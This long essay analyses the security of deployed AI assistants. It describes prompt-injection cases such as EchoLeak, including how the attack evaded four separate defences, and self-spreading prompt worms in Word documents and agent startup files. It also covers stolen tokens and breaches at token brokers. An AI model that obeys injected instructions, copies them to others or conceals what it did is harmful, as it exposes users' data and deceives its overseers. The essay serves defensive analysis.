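The security company Aim Security found a way to steal a company's confidential data by sending an employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack, which targeted Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's Office programs. The attacker had no access to Copilot and no insider help. The employee only had to use Copilot occasionally for normal work.

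The email had to get past four defences:

- Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections missed the instructions because they read like a request to the human recipient.
- Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, so the instructions had it put the secret data in a web address. Its filter removed ordinary links from answers but missed a less common format.
- The employee might never have clicked on a link, so the address belonged to an image, which the program loaded automatically.
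- A security policy allowed images only from approved sites. One approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch any address it received, and it passed the data on to the attacker.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

Four defences that each stop 90 percent of attacks would together let through only 1 in 10,000 if their failures were independent. That calculation doesn't apply to a patient attacker who can study the defences one at a time and find a gap in each, which is roughly what Aim Security did.

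Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after Aim Security found it, and customers did not have to do anything. The details became public on 11 June. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection stealing data from an AI product in real use, but *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier demonstrations, including two from August 2024 against Slack's AI and Copilot itself. EchoLeak may be the first such attack that needed no click, though the meaning of "zero-click" varies. EchoLeak is called zero-click even though the employee must ask Copilot a question, whereas Nassi and colleagues classify attacks that need the same kind of question as "1/2-click".

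### Cases from 2026

*ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack that took data from accounts connected to ChatGPT, including Gmail and Outlook. The attack became public on 8 January 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that Radware told OpenAI about it in September 2025 and that OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in mid-December. ChatGPT users were therefore exposed for about three months after Radware told OpenAI.

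In June, *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that attackers could use notifications on an Android phone to take over Gemini. The Gemini invitation study had warned that notifications might be the next route, since some assistants process them as they arrive. Sending a WhatsApp message requires a phone number rather than an email address, so keeping an email address private does not protect against this attack.

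Four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes the one that Manifold Security discovered against Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. Any other extension in the same browser could make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Claude's extension ran one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicked, but it didn't check whether a person had clicked, so another extension could fake the click with six lines of code. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", Claude would read the data silently.

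This attack forges the user's request instead of hiding instructions in content. It is an ordinary software flaw with a standard fix, because browsers can tell a real click from a simulated one. Another of the July attacks poisoned the assistant's memory, which can keep it compromised after the original message is gone.

The September case used a hidden connection between different people's ChatGPT sessions. ChatGPT runs code in isolated workspaces called containers. As TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains, Check Point Research found that all the containers could reach the same internal service for installing software. One user's container could leave text there for another user's container to read.

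An attacker could put instructions in this shared space and then get the victim to use a prompt or open a shared conversation that directed ChatGPT to them. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT answered the victim's question as usual while it fetched email from the victim's Gmail account and left it for the attacker. Blocking the container's internet access would not have stopped the theft, because the data could reach the attacker's session without leaving OpenAI's systems. OpenAI has closed this route by taking the service out of use.

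### How often attacks succeed

Researchers publish attacks that work, so these cases don't show how often a typical attempt succeeds. Tests of many attempts give a success rate, but published rates go out of date quickly and different tests count different things.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested whether several 2025 models would try to carry out an attacker's instructions. Matsuoka (2026) gives the results in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

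| Models | Tried to steal login details | Tried to send phishing messages | Tried to download or run malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 (average) | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model | 27% | 48% | 28% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 37% | 48% | 49% |

The test counted an attempt even if the assistant's tools then blocked it, so the rate of actual harm would be lower. But the attacks did not adapt to each model, as a determined attacker's would. The gap between the models is large enough to matter when choosing a model for a self-hosted assistant, though newer open models may do better.

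Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, now several versions old, in its Chrome extension against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports that about 1 percent of attacks succeeded, which Anthropic calls a "meaningful risk".

Anthropic describes that figure as a percentage of the attacks the model encountered. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. The defence would be far stronger if 1 percent were instead the share of environments that the attacker broke into after all 100 attempts. A success rate means little without the number of attempts and a clear denominator.

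A low success rate can still produce many victims. If attackers' instructions reach assistants 10 million times and 0.1 percent of those exposures succeed, the result is 10,000 hijacks. At that success rate, someone whose assistant reads one malicious message a week has about a 5 percent chance of a hijack within a year.

If 10 percent of recipients use the assistant, the attacker has to send 100 million emails to reach 10 million users and get those 10,000 successes. At the invented prices used earlier, the emails cost $100,000, or a tenth of a cent each. Victims worth $10 each bring in the same amount, which leaves nothing to cover the cost of finding the flaw. Victims worth $40 each bring in $400,000. A 0.1 percent success rate might therefore be low enough to deter criminals from attacking assistants with few connected accounts, but not assistants with many.

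An average success rate also doesn't show how the successes are distributed. A rate of 1 in 1,000 could mean that each message works on 1 user in 1,000, or that 1 message in 1,000 works on nearly everyone with the same version of the assistant. The second is worse because an attacker could try 1,000 different messages on a private test account, with about a 63 percent chance of finding one that works, and then send only that one. The provider would see few failed attempts that could warn it before the working message went out. Small differences between users make this extreme case unlikely, but any attacker who can test in advance should do better than the published average.

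### Instructions that copy themselves

A self-spreading injection, which researchers call an AI worm, makes each compromised assistant send copies of the injection to other people. The number of victims can then grow without further work by the attacker, who would otherwise have to send more messages to reach more people.

*Not what you've signed up for* (2023) included an early version of an AI worm, in which an assistant in a mock-up read an email and composed the same email to all the user's contacts. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) developed the idea into Morris II, named after the Morris worm of 1988. To avoid releasing it, they ran it on virtual machines against an email program they had written.

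One version of Morris II exploited retrieval-augmented generation, in which an assistant searches stored documents and adds the relevant ones to the model's input. The assistant stores a malicious email when it arrives. Later, when writing a reply to someone else, it retrieves the stored email as background. The email's instructions make the model include private data and a copy of the instructions in the reply. The recipient's assistant stores that reply, and the process repeats. Cohen and his co-authors call this spread passive because the stored email has no effect until another email prompts the assistant to retrieve it.

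A self-replicating prompt is an input x for which the model's output contains x again. One form is G(w ‖ x ‖ y) → payload ‖ x, where G is the model, ‖ joins pieces of text, and w and y are the harmless text around x. The payload is the harmful part of the output, such as private data. If the model drops or rewords too much of x, the prompt stops replicating.

Later tests of Morris II used emails from 20 Enron employees. Matsuoka reports that in one setup, about one in five of the generated messages compromised a new assistant. Over a chain of 20 assistants, the copying and data theft kept working almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the rate fell to 64 percent with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models are now old. The stolen data went to other users in the chain rather than to the attacker, so this version would have been more useful for embarrassing people than for making money.

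Cohen and colleagues also built a detector, which caught every copy in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of harmless messages. At that rate, someone who sends 40 emails a day would get a false alarm roughly every other day.

### When a worm keeps spreading

A worm keeps growing only if each compromised assistant compromises more than one other on average. Epidemiologists use the same number, R, for diseases. For an assistant, a simple version is:

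R = k × s × p

Here k is the number of different people to whom a compromised assistant sends copies before someone stops it, s is the share of those people who use a vulnerable assistant, and p is the chance that a copy compromises such an assistant. If p is one in five, as in the Morris II test, R exceeds 1 when k is greater than 5/s.

| Share of contacts using a vulnerable assistant | Copies each assistant must send for R to reach 1 |
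|---|---|
| 5% | 100 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 25% | 20 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 100% | 5 |

If only 5 percent of Ruth's contacts use a vulnerable assistant, her dot would have to write to 100 people before anyone noticed to keep the worm going. In a company where everyone has the same vulnerable assistant, writing to five people is enough to keep it going, and writing to six makes it grow. The average share of people with a vulnerable assistant can therefore be too low across a country to sustain a worm, but well above the threshold in individual workplaces.

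Popularity has a larger effect here than in the break-even model. When R is below 1, each assistant that the attacker compromises directly leads to a total of 1/(1 − R) compromised assistants, including itself. If the assistant's share doubles and R rises from 0.45 to 0.9, that total rises from about 1.8 to 10. The 10,000 successes in the earlier example would then become 100,000 without the attacker sending more emails. When R is above 1, the number keeps growing until users run out of uncompromised contacts or a provider intervenes.

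Rival assistants that share a weakness can also together sustain a worm that neither could sustain alone. If each compromised assistant compromises an average of 0.5 others of its own kind and 0.6 of the rival kind, R is 0.5 within each kind but 1.1 across both. In Matsuoka's similar example with two groups of agents, the combined figure is 1.092, and better isolation reduces it to 0.381.

The formula does not measure how fast a worm spreads. Morris II's passive version spread only when people's assistants wrote emails, so a provider might have days to respond. The provider would have less time if assistants answered mail by themselves.

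### From Morris II to Word documents

Brodt and colleagues argue that "prompt injection" is now too narrow a name for attacks like these, and use "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware. They divide such an attack into seven stages:

1. Initial access, when the instructions reach the model.
2. Privilege escalation, when they get past its safety training.
3. Reconnaissance, when they use the model to find out what it can reach.
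4. Persistence, when they remain in stored data or memory.
5. Command and control, when the assistant fetches new orders from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement, when the attack spreads to other apps or people.
7. Actions on the objective, such as theft.

An attack can skip stages, and none of the 36 studies and incidents they examined included all seven.

Lateral movement appeared in none of the 3 cases from 2023, 3 of the 12 from 2024, and 8 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. This category includes moving between apps on one device, so not all of these attacks could spread to other people. The list consists of prominent cases, most of them demonstrations by researchers, so it mainly shows what has become possible. It would show a rise even if criminals had carried out no such attacks.

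Later in 2026, researchers showed that self-copying instructions could spread through products people already use. In July, after 144 days of coordination with Microsoft, Håkon Måløy published an attack on Copilot for Word in En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026). Joos (2026) explains in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* that the instructions are in tiny white text, which Copilot can read because it discards colour and font size. When someone uses the document as a source for a new one, Copilot copies the instructions into the new file. Colleagues then spread the worm by sharing their work, so the assistant never has to send anything. Antipov (2026) reports in *Скрытые команды в Word заставляют Copilot распространять ИИ-червя* that the attack still worked after two patches and two versions of GPT.

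A self-hosted assistant can also keep spreading an attack after its owner restarts it. In 2,250 trials with OpenClaw on an isolated network, Matsuoka tested whether a single message could make the agent write malicious instructions into its startup file and pass them to other agents. The whole attack succeeded in 63 percent of trials. Blocking the harmful command did not always stop the copying, so an agent could spread the worm while appearing to work normally.

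Experiments have produced different results on how much a written warning helps. In the OpenClaw trials, even the most specific warning reduced the attacks' success rate only from 65 to 37 percent. But The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL reduced the spread in their experiments to almost zero with a one-paragraph warning. The two sets of experiments used different agents and instructions. A provider could reasonably add such a warning, since it takes almost no effort, but should not rely on it.

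OpenAI found self-replicating injections in its own models in June 2026, while it was training GPT-5.6 to resist attacks. It had told its automated attacker, GPT-Red, to make a model repeat an injection where others would read it. In one example from CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a user asked for a reply to an email from a personal trainer's assistant. Hidden text in the email gave a harmless-sounding reason to quote the whole message, and the model did, so its reply also contained the hidden instructions. This worked on a version of GPT-5.4-mini, and a more complicated attack through Slack worked on GPT-5.5. OpenAI now trains its models against these attacks.

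Nobody has publicly documented a self-spreading prompt injection among ordinary users' assistants. When OpenAI disclosed its findings on 25 September 2026, it said it had seen no sign of one outside its training environments. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, adds that the tools in those environments were simulated. The instructions for assistants in the phishing campaign that Barracuda described in October were meant to change a summary, not to copy themselves.

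In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, Miessler suggested in August that attackers may be building lists of targets and waiting until more people have AI reading their mail. He has no evidence of such a plan, but the threshold in R gives attackers a reason to wait, because a worm released too early would die out and reveal the flaw to providers. Waiting is also risky, since a provider may find the flaw first or replace the model, and the attacker would have to start again.

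## Stealing the logins and tokens an assistant depends on

An attacker who uses hidden instructions has to find wording that the model will follow. A thief logged in as Ruth can ask her dot for her mail, because the request appears to come from her. A thief with a working token for her Gmail can get the mail without the dot. Training the model to ignore strangers' instructions doesn't stop either thief.

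The number of people exposed depends on where the thief breaks in. Malware on a laptop usually exposes only the laptop's owner, while a break-in at a company that stores tokens can expose all of its customers.

### How a copied cookie gets past the password

When Ruth logs in to ChatGPT, the site checks her password and a code from her phone. It then gives her browser a session cookie so she doesn't have to repeat both checks on every page. A thief who copies the cookie to another computer skips both checks, so a stronger password or a passkey wouldn't help.

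In late August 2026, Anthropic emailed Claude users whose sessions criminals had stolen with infostealers. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) lists six families of malware: Vidar, Lumma, StealC, RedLine and Acreed on Windows, and Atomic Stealer on a few Macs. Anthropic had no reason to think any of it was related to Claude. Such malware typically arrives with an unofficial download or a malicious app, and one victim traced the infection to a pirated game.

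Anthropic's list included RedLine and Lumma, although police had already acted against RedLine in October 2024 and Lumma in May 2025, according to the security company EclecticIQ. EclecticIQ expects infostealers to keep spreading because they cost little to run and criminals keep buying stolen logins. It also found fake installation pages for Claude Code and Gemini CLI, two AI tools for programmers. The criminals behind those pages used the popularity of AI products to lure victims, much as the ClawHavoc attackers had done with OpenClaw.

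The thieves could find Claude sessions in data the malware had already collected, so they did not have to look for Claude users. *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Anthropic telling victims that their computers might have been infected "for some time" and that someone had only now begun to pick out the Claude sessions.

This makes the break-even share close to zero, as it was for hidden text in phishing emails. Suppose a criminal has data from 100,000 infected computers, and 3 percent of them hold a Claude session (an invented share). One search finds 3,000 sessions, or 6,000 if Claude's share doubles. The sorting also takes less work with AI. Anthropic (2025) reported that fraudsters already used AI to analyse stolen data.

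Anthropic signed the victims out, removed their saved cards and refunded charges that it identified as unauthorised. Signing out makes the stolen cookie useless, but malware still on the computer can copy the next one and may also capture a new password. Anthropic therefore told victims to remove the malware before setting a new password and turning on two-factor authentication for the email account they use with Claude.

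### What an assistant's session adds for the thief

An infostealer on Ruth's laptop would take her Gmail, Slack and supermarket cookies as well as her ChatGPT cookie. The thief could probably open those accounts directly, so the ChatGPT session adds less access than the dot's blast radius suggests.

The stolen ChatGPT login still lets the thief reach accounts that Ruth never opens on that laptop, such as a work Slack account that she uses only at the office. The thief can also read her old chats and the assistant's memories of her. Even if Ruth signs out of Gmail on all her devices, the thief can keep reading her mail through the dot until she also signs out of ChatGPT or disconnects Gmail.

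Self-hosted assistants store more data on the machine itself. TechNadu's *Infostealer Evolves to Target AI Agents, OpenClaw Configurations* describes malware that stole the keys for a victim's OpenClaw assistant, its memory logs, and the "soul" files that shape how the assistant behaves. The malware took them by accident while searching broadly for folders with certain names. The thief still got notes about the victim's daily life that might not exist in any single account.

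Later malware deliberately targeted AI products. In *Fake Claude Code, Real Malware*, Vincent and Rousseau (2026) describe a campaign from May that they call the first built to steal API keys from AI coding assistants. That claim is hard to prove, and their employer sells AI security. In October, Symantec found that new versions of an infostealer called Aoki had begun stealing credentials for AI assistants too. Earlier versions took browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers. According to Coker (2026), in *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*, the newest version also takes ChatGPT and Claude cookies, tokens for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Gemini, and credentials for Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing service.

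Criminals have added AI credential files to their lists of things to steal, which shows that they are interested but not how much they would pay. Adding a few file names takes almost no effort, so Symantec's conclusion that criminals now value AI credentials as highly as payment cards and cryptocurrency wallets seems too strong.

### Whether thieves want AI usage or connected data

Someone who steals an assistant's login can use it to run AI tasks at the victim's expense (LLMjacking) or to read the victim's data. On personal computers, the evidence is mostly of LLMjacking.

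According to Anthropic's email, thieves used the stolen sessions to consume victims' usage. Arntz (2026), in *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense*, explains how this can cost the victim money. A paid Claude plan includes a usage allowance, and subscribers can prepay for extra credits and turn on auto-reload, which buys more whenever the balance runs low. A thief can use up the allowance and the credits, then trigger further purchases on the saved card. Arntz thinks free AI capacity was the likely motive, though the exposed data could also be useful for fraud.

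Tom's Guide's *Urgent Claude AI warning* describes thieves making money more directly, by using hijacked accounts to buy Claude gift subscriptions. The sum in the headline is $600. If a thief resold the gifts for a tenth of that, one account would bring in $60. Herley's sources priced a hijacked computer at no more than 18 cents, so $60 is the price of at least 333 of them. The thief can also send a gift subscription to anyone, unlike groceries ordered through Ruth's dot.

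The evidence for data theft is weaker. Symantec pointed out that a stolen AI key, unlike a stolen card number, can give a thief access to a developer's code and cloud services. But Aoki targets cryptocurrency, which suggests that its users mainly want money. None of these reports documents a thief using a stolen Claude or ChatGPT session to search someone's connected email.

Using a stolen login or token to read the victim's data would be much harder to notice than using it to run up usage. When a thief uses up the account's allowance, the victim can't work and the provider has to refund the charges, but asking three questions about unpaid invoices uses hardly any of the allowance. Theft of usage is therefore probably overrepresented among recorded cases, though nobody knows by how much.

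At companies that hold tokens for others, the record looks quite different. In the largest case, the thieves were clearly after data.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, bought it in 2024, according to The Record. Drift's customers commonly connected it to Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) says Drift could also connect to Google Workspace and many other applications. These connections made Salesloft a token broker, a company that stores access tokens for many users or services.

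Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that Salesloft hired to investigate. They show how the attackers reached the tokens:

1. Between March and June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where the company kept its code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and searched for secrets.
2. They got into the AWS environment that ran Drift.
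3. They took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services.
4. They used those tokens to copy the customers' data.

The attackers didn't have to fool the chat agent. The Hacker News (2025) reported that, in early September, investigators still didn't know how the attackers had got into the GitHub account.

Google threat researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers then exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August. They searched the data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a service that stores companies' data. Google judged that collecting such credentials was the attackers' main aim.

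Google knew of more than 700 organisations that were "potentially" affected by the breach, according to The Hacker News (2025). By early September, 22 had publicly confirmed that they were affected. The true number is probably much closer to 700, because a company can be a victim without announcing it.

Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites and used Drift to let visitors to its own site get in touch, published the most detailed account by a victim. Cloudflare (2025) found that the attackers first logged in to the company's Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August. They spent part of the next two days working out what the account contained and how much they could request at once. On 17 August they copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide what they had done.

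Customers had sometimes pasted keys and passwords into those support cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it saw no sign of misuse. The theft also put at risk customers who had never used Drift and had only asked Cloudflare for help.

The attackers were probably already testing credentials from elsewhere. On 9 August, three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account, they tested a token belonging to a Cloudflare customer, but it didn't work. Cloudflare couldn't tell where they had got the token, but thought they might have taken it from another Drift customer.

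Like any thief who gets into a broker, the Drift attackers could steal first and look for valuable victims afterwards, whereas Herley's attacker has to guess which targets are viable.

### Shutting off the stolen tokens

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known data theft and about five months after the intrusion at Salesloft began. Cloudflare and Workday, a maker of business software, both learned on 23 August that they were victims.

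At first, Salesloft believed that only customers who had connected Salesforce were affected. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the attackers had also used Drift Email tokens on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked the tokens, so the attackers may have had access to the mail for up to 19 days. They could reach only the accounts that people had connected to Drift, not other mailboxes in the same companies.

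Salesloft could disable all the stolen OAuth tokens by changing the keys that identified Drift to the other services. It couldn't do this for customers who had connected a service with an ordinary API key, so each of them had to revoke the key at that service.

Other brokers had similar breaches. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) describes one in November 2025 at Gainsight, whose software helps companies keep their customers. In June 2026, attackers used an old test credential to get into Klue, another company whose product connects to Salesforce, and added code that collected OAuth tokens. ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026) dates the start of the attack to 11 June. Salesforce cut off Klue's connection six days later.

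### Why many agents share a token manager

Drift held tokens for its own product, but a newer kind of broker holds them for agents that other companies build. In *Back to the Future*, presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2025, Luo, Wang and colleagues called this "OAuth-as-a-Service" and explained how it came about.

A few large companies used to run most of the services that linked people's accounts, and each managed its own tokens. Now many small developers build agents, and every agent needs tokens for every tool it uses. OAuth is complicated and easy to get wrong. In a hypothetical case where 1,000 developers each supported 20 tools, they would have to build 20,000 integrations in total. A shared token manager can build one integration for each of the 20 tools and rent them to all the developers.

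The manager records each permission as a "connection", which links one tool, one agent and one user. The agent stores only the connection's ID, which isn't secret, and the manager stores the token. When the agent needs to read a file, it identifies itself with its developer's API key and sends the connection ID. Depending on the design, the manager either returns the token to the agent or forwards the request with the token attached.

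That API key is more powerful than any one user's token. Someone who steals it can pose as the agent and may be able to use the connections of everyone who relies on the agent. Replacing the key ends the thief's access if the manager only forwards requests. But if the manager hands over tokens, the thief can copy them and keep using them after the developer has replaced the key.

Splitting the work between the agent and the manager also brings back old flaws. The OAuth standard is written for a single program that starts the sign-in and stores the resulting token. In the new design, the agent starts the sign-in and the manager stores the token. The standard doesn't cover how they should coordinate, so companies have invented their own methods, some of them insecure.

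One resulting attack is a version of session fixation. Suppose Ruth and an attacker both use the same honest agent. The attacker starts to connect a Google account but sends the sign-in link to Ruth instead of opening it. Ruth sees a real Google page for an agent she trusts and approves access. The manager then stores the token for Ruth's account under the attacker's connection, so the attacker can read her mail through the agent.

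A traditional app can prevent this by checking that the same browser started and finished the sign-in. The token manager can't easily do that, because only the agent can identify the logged-in user. Luo and colleagues also describe attacks in which a malicious agent targets an honest agent or a malicious tool targets an honest tool. In these attacks, the attacker can take over a victim's account at the connected service without the victim's explicit consent.

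### Hours inside a token manager

In May 2026, attackers broke into Composio, a company that manages tokens for AI agents. Composio (2026) reported that the attackers tried many attacks generated by a language model until one got them into an internal AI tool that the company used to watch for failing connectors. From there, they reached the systems that repaired connectors automatically, and eventually ran their own code where Composio carried out its customers' tool calls.

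Composio listed 5,001 compromised connections to GitHub, 12 to Gmail and 29 to other services, several of which were its own test accounts. It put the total at about 0.3 percent of all active connections, which implies roughly 1.7 million active connections. The damage may have been greater, because a temporary store that the attackers could probably read held 5,241 Composio API keys, each of which could have given access to many users' connections. Composio couldn't say whether the attackers had used the keys.

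The attackers also used Gmail tokens belonging to some employees of Composio, whose business was protecting tokens. Several of the company's secondary systems let people log in by clicking a link in an email, so anyone who could read an employee's mail could get in. Email recovery has the same weakness.

Composio disclosed the breach on 21 May and told customers to check GitHub activity between 1:05 and 9:15 a.m. that day. It revoked everyone's GitHub tokens, then tokens for about 100 other services. It could not revoke just under 5 percent of connections itself. If that means 5 percent of 1.7 million, someone else may have had to act on up to about 84,000 tokens. Google, for example, refused to revoke some tokens that a company's administrator had approved for all staff.

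Composio also warned that deleting a connection on its platform may not disable the token. To make sure the token no longer works, a user has to revoke it at the service that issued it.

Many victims had no relationship with Composio. Hyperagent used Composio to connect its product to other services, and reported in *Composio Security Incident* that the breach had exposed some of its customers' GitHub tokens. Some of Mintlify's customers were also affected, and Mintlify ended its Composio integrations. Someone like Ruth could read an assistant's privacy policy carefully and still not realise that another company held her tokens.

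Composio later began storing API keys in a form that a thief can't turn back into working keys, let customers manage their own encryption keys, and added a way to forward requests instead of giving tokens to agents.

A token store can also leak without a break-in. In January 2026, researchers found that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had left its database open to anyone. According to The Hacker News, this exposed 1.5 million API tokens, though that does not mean anyone stole them.

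### From a laptop at Context.ai to Vercel's customers

The Context.ai case combined an infostealer, a broker and a third company. It began with an infection on a Context.ai employee's computer.

An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and apps for other companies, had given the AI toolmaker Context.ai access to a work Google account. In about February 2026, the Lumma infostealer infected a computer at Context.ai. Trend Micro traced the attack from that computer to Context.ai's Google Workspace tokens, and then to Vercel. The attackers used the token for the Vercel employee's Google account to take over that person's access to Vercel and enter its internal systems.

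The attackers could read some Vercel customers' environment variables, settings a program reads when it runs. These often include database passwords and keys for other services. VPNCentral's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets* reports that Vercel told affected customers to replace any variables they had not marked as "sensitive". Vercel found no evidence that the attackers had read the ones marked sensitive.

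Vercel published its bulletin on 19 April, about two months after the infection. (Trend Micro later corrected an early analysis that had put the start in June 2024, nearly two years before the bulletin.) Vercel did not say how many customers were affected. *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach* (Apostol, 2026) reports that Vercel later found more compromised accounts and said the Context.ai compromise might have affected hundreds of Context.ai users at many organisations. Vercel also found signs of an earlier, apparently unrelated breach.

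The attacker did not use the Vercel employee's password. Trend Micro points out that an approved app keeps its own token, which usually still works after the user changes the password. Vercel could have enforced strong passwords and two-factor authentication for all its staff and still lost control of the account. To prevent this, it would have needed to know that an employee had connected Context.ai and decide whether the tool should have that much access.

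In November 2026, three more companies that supply software developers, WorkOS, Northflank and Trigger.dev, disclosed break-ins. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) links the disclosures to a wave of attacks in which hackers steal AI access tokens for LLMjacking and use AI tools to work faster. So thieves who want AI usage now target companies as well as personal computers. Stealing AI usage is different from stealing the tokens that open people's mail and files, so these three breaches should count as further cases like Drift only if there is evidence that the attackers took such tokens.

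### Comparing the three routes

| Route and case | Who was exposed | Time until the response | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device: Claude sessions, August 2026 | Usually one person per infected computer | Possibly long after infection | Anthropic could sign the user out, but remaining malware could copy the next session |
| Broker: Drift, August 2025 | Potentially more than 700 organisations | 12 days after the first known data theft | Central for OAuth tokens; customers had to replace API keys |
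| Broker: Composio, May 2026 | At least 5,042 connections | Same day | Central for more than 95 percent of connections |
| Chain: Context.ai and Vercel, early 2026 | Potentially hundreds of Context.ai users, plus an unknown number of Vercel customers | About two months after infection | Each company had to revoke its own tokens; Vercel's customers had to replace their own keys |

One infected laptop exposes the fewest people, but infostealers infect so many laptops that they may do the most harm in total. The table doesn't show whether they do, because Anthropic did not say how many sessions it had ended.

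Ruth has the most control over her own device, where she can avoid pirated software and sign out of sessions she no longer needs. Her main protection against theft from a broker is to connect fewer accounts, since she can't inspect the broker's security and may not know that it exists. In a chain, the people who could have prevented the theft may work at companies she has never dealt with.

A fast response helps less than the times in the table suggest, because thieves can copy data quickly. The export from Cloudflare took just over three minutes, so nobody was likely to stop it once it had started. But it began more than four days after the attackers first logged in, and noticing a Drift token in use from an unfamiliar address during that time could have prevented the theft. Composio's response within a day protected most of its connections but could not recover what the attackers had already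 taken.

An attacker can also afford to spend more on breaking into a larger token store. Suppose an attack costs $1 million and each token is worth $10 to the thief. The thief would have to steal 100,000 tokens to recover the cost, which is about 6 percent of Composio's estimated connections. If one in ten of ChatGPT's 100 million paying subscribers had connected three accounts, OpenAI would hold 30 million tokens, and the thief would need about 0.3 percent of them.

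None of these breaches reached the stores where OpenAI and Anthropic keep their users' tokens. Both companies can spend far more on security than Composio or Salesloft, and they need to, because a thief could gain more from attacking them. At the same invented prices, a $1 million attack would lose money if the thief expected to steal 1 percent of Composio's tokens, worth about $170,000, but would be profitable if the thief expected to steal 1 percent of OpenAI's, worth $3 million.

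## How threat models for deployed assistants treat scale and pooled access

The table for Ruth's dot left likelihood unknown. To estimate it, a provider needs to know three things that earlier sections showed to matter: how many users one flaw exposes, how many accounts an attacker can reach through one user, and how much more attackers will try as the product grows. Most published methods describe the reachable accounts in words rather than numbers. Few count the exposed users, and none includes a way to estimate the increase in attackers' efforts.

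### STRIDE, the older baseline

Two Microsoft engineers, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, devised STRIDE in 1999. The analyst draws a diagram of how data moves through a product, marks the trust boundaries, and checks each part for six kinds of threat, whose initials form the name. For Ruth's dot they might be:

- Spoofing: a thief logs in with her copied session cookie.
- Tampering: someone plants a false note in the dot's memory.
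- Repudiation: nobody can prove whether Ruth or the dot posted a Slack message.
- Information disclosure: her mail leaks through an image address.
- Denial of service: a thief uses up her monthly allowance.
- Elevation of privilege: a stranger who can only send her email gets the use of her calendar.

The last category can include indirect prompt injection, but only if the analyst thinks of it. An ordinary diagram shows an email as data flowing into the dot and doesn't mark it as a possible source of commands. For this reason, the security firm Trail of Bits argues that traditional threat models miss the risk.

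STRIDE leaves out the number of users, and the accounts behind the dot appear only if the analyst draws them. Microsoft once paired it with a scoring scheme called DREAD, which covered the first of the three questions by including a score for "affected users" (the A). Microsoft later dropped DREAD, largely because people scored the same flaw so differently.

### OWASP's ten risks for agents

In December 2025, OWASP (2025) published a list of ten risks for AI agents, separate from its better-known list for applications built on language models. More than 100 specialists worked on the agent list.

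| Entry | What it could mean for Ruth |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Hidden text in an email changes what the dot is trying to do |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The dot uses a permitted tool harmfully, such as by deleting files |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Someone with no access to her Drive uses the dot's access |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A plugin she installs is malicious |
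| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Text the dot reads ends up running as a program |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | A planted note affects tasks weeks later |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | The dot trusts a forged message from another agent |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads to others |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A false summary persuades her to approve a payment |
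| ASI10 Rogue agents | The dot acts outside its task and hides it |

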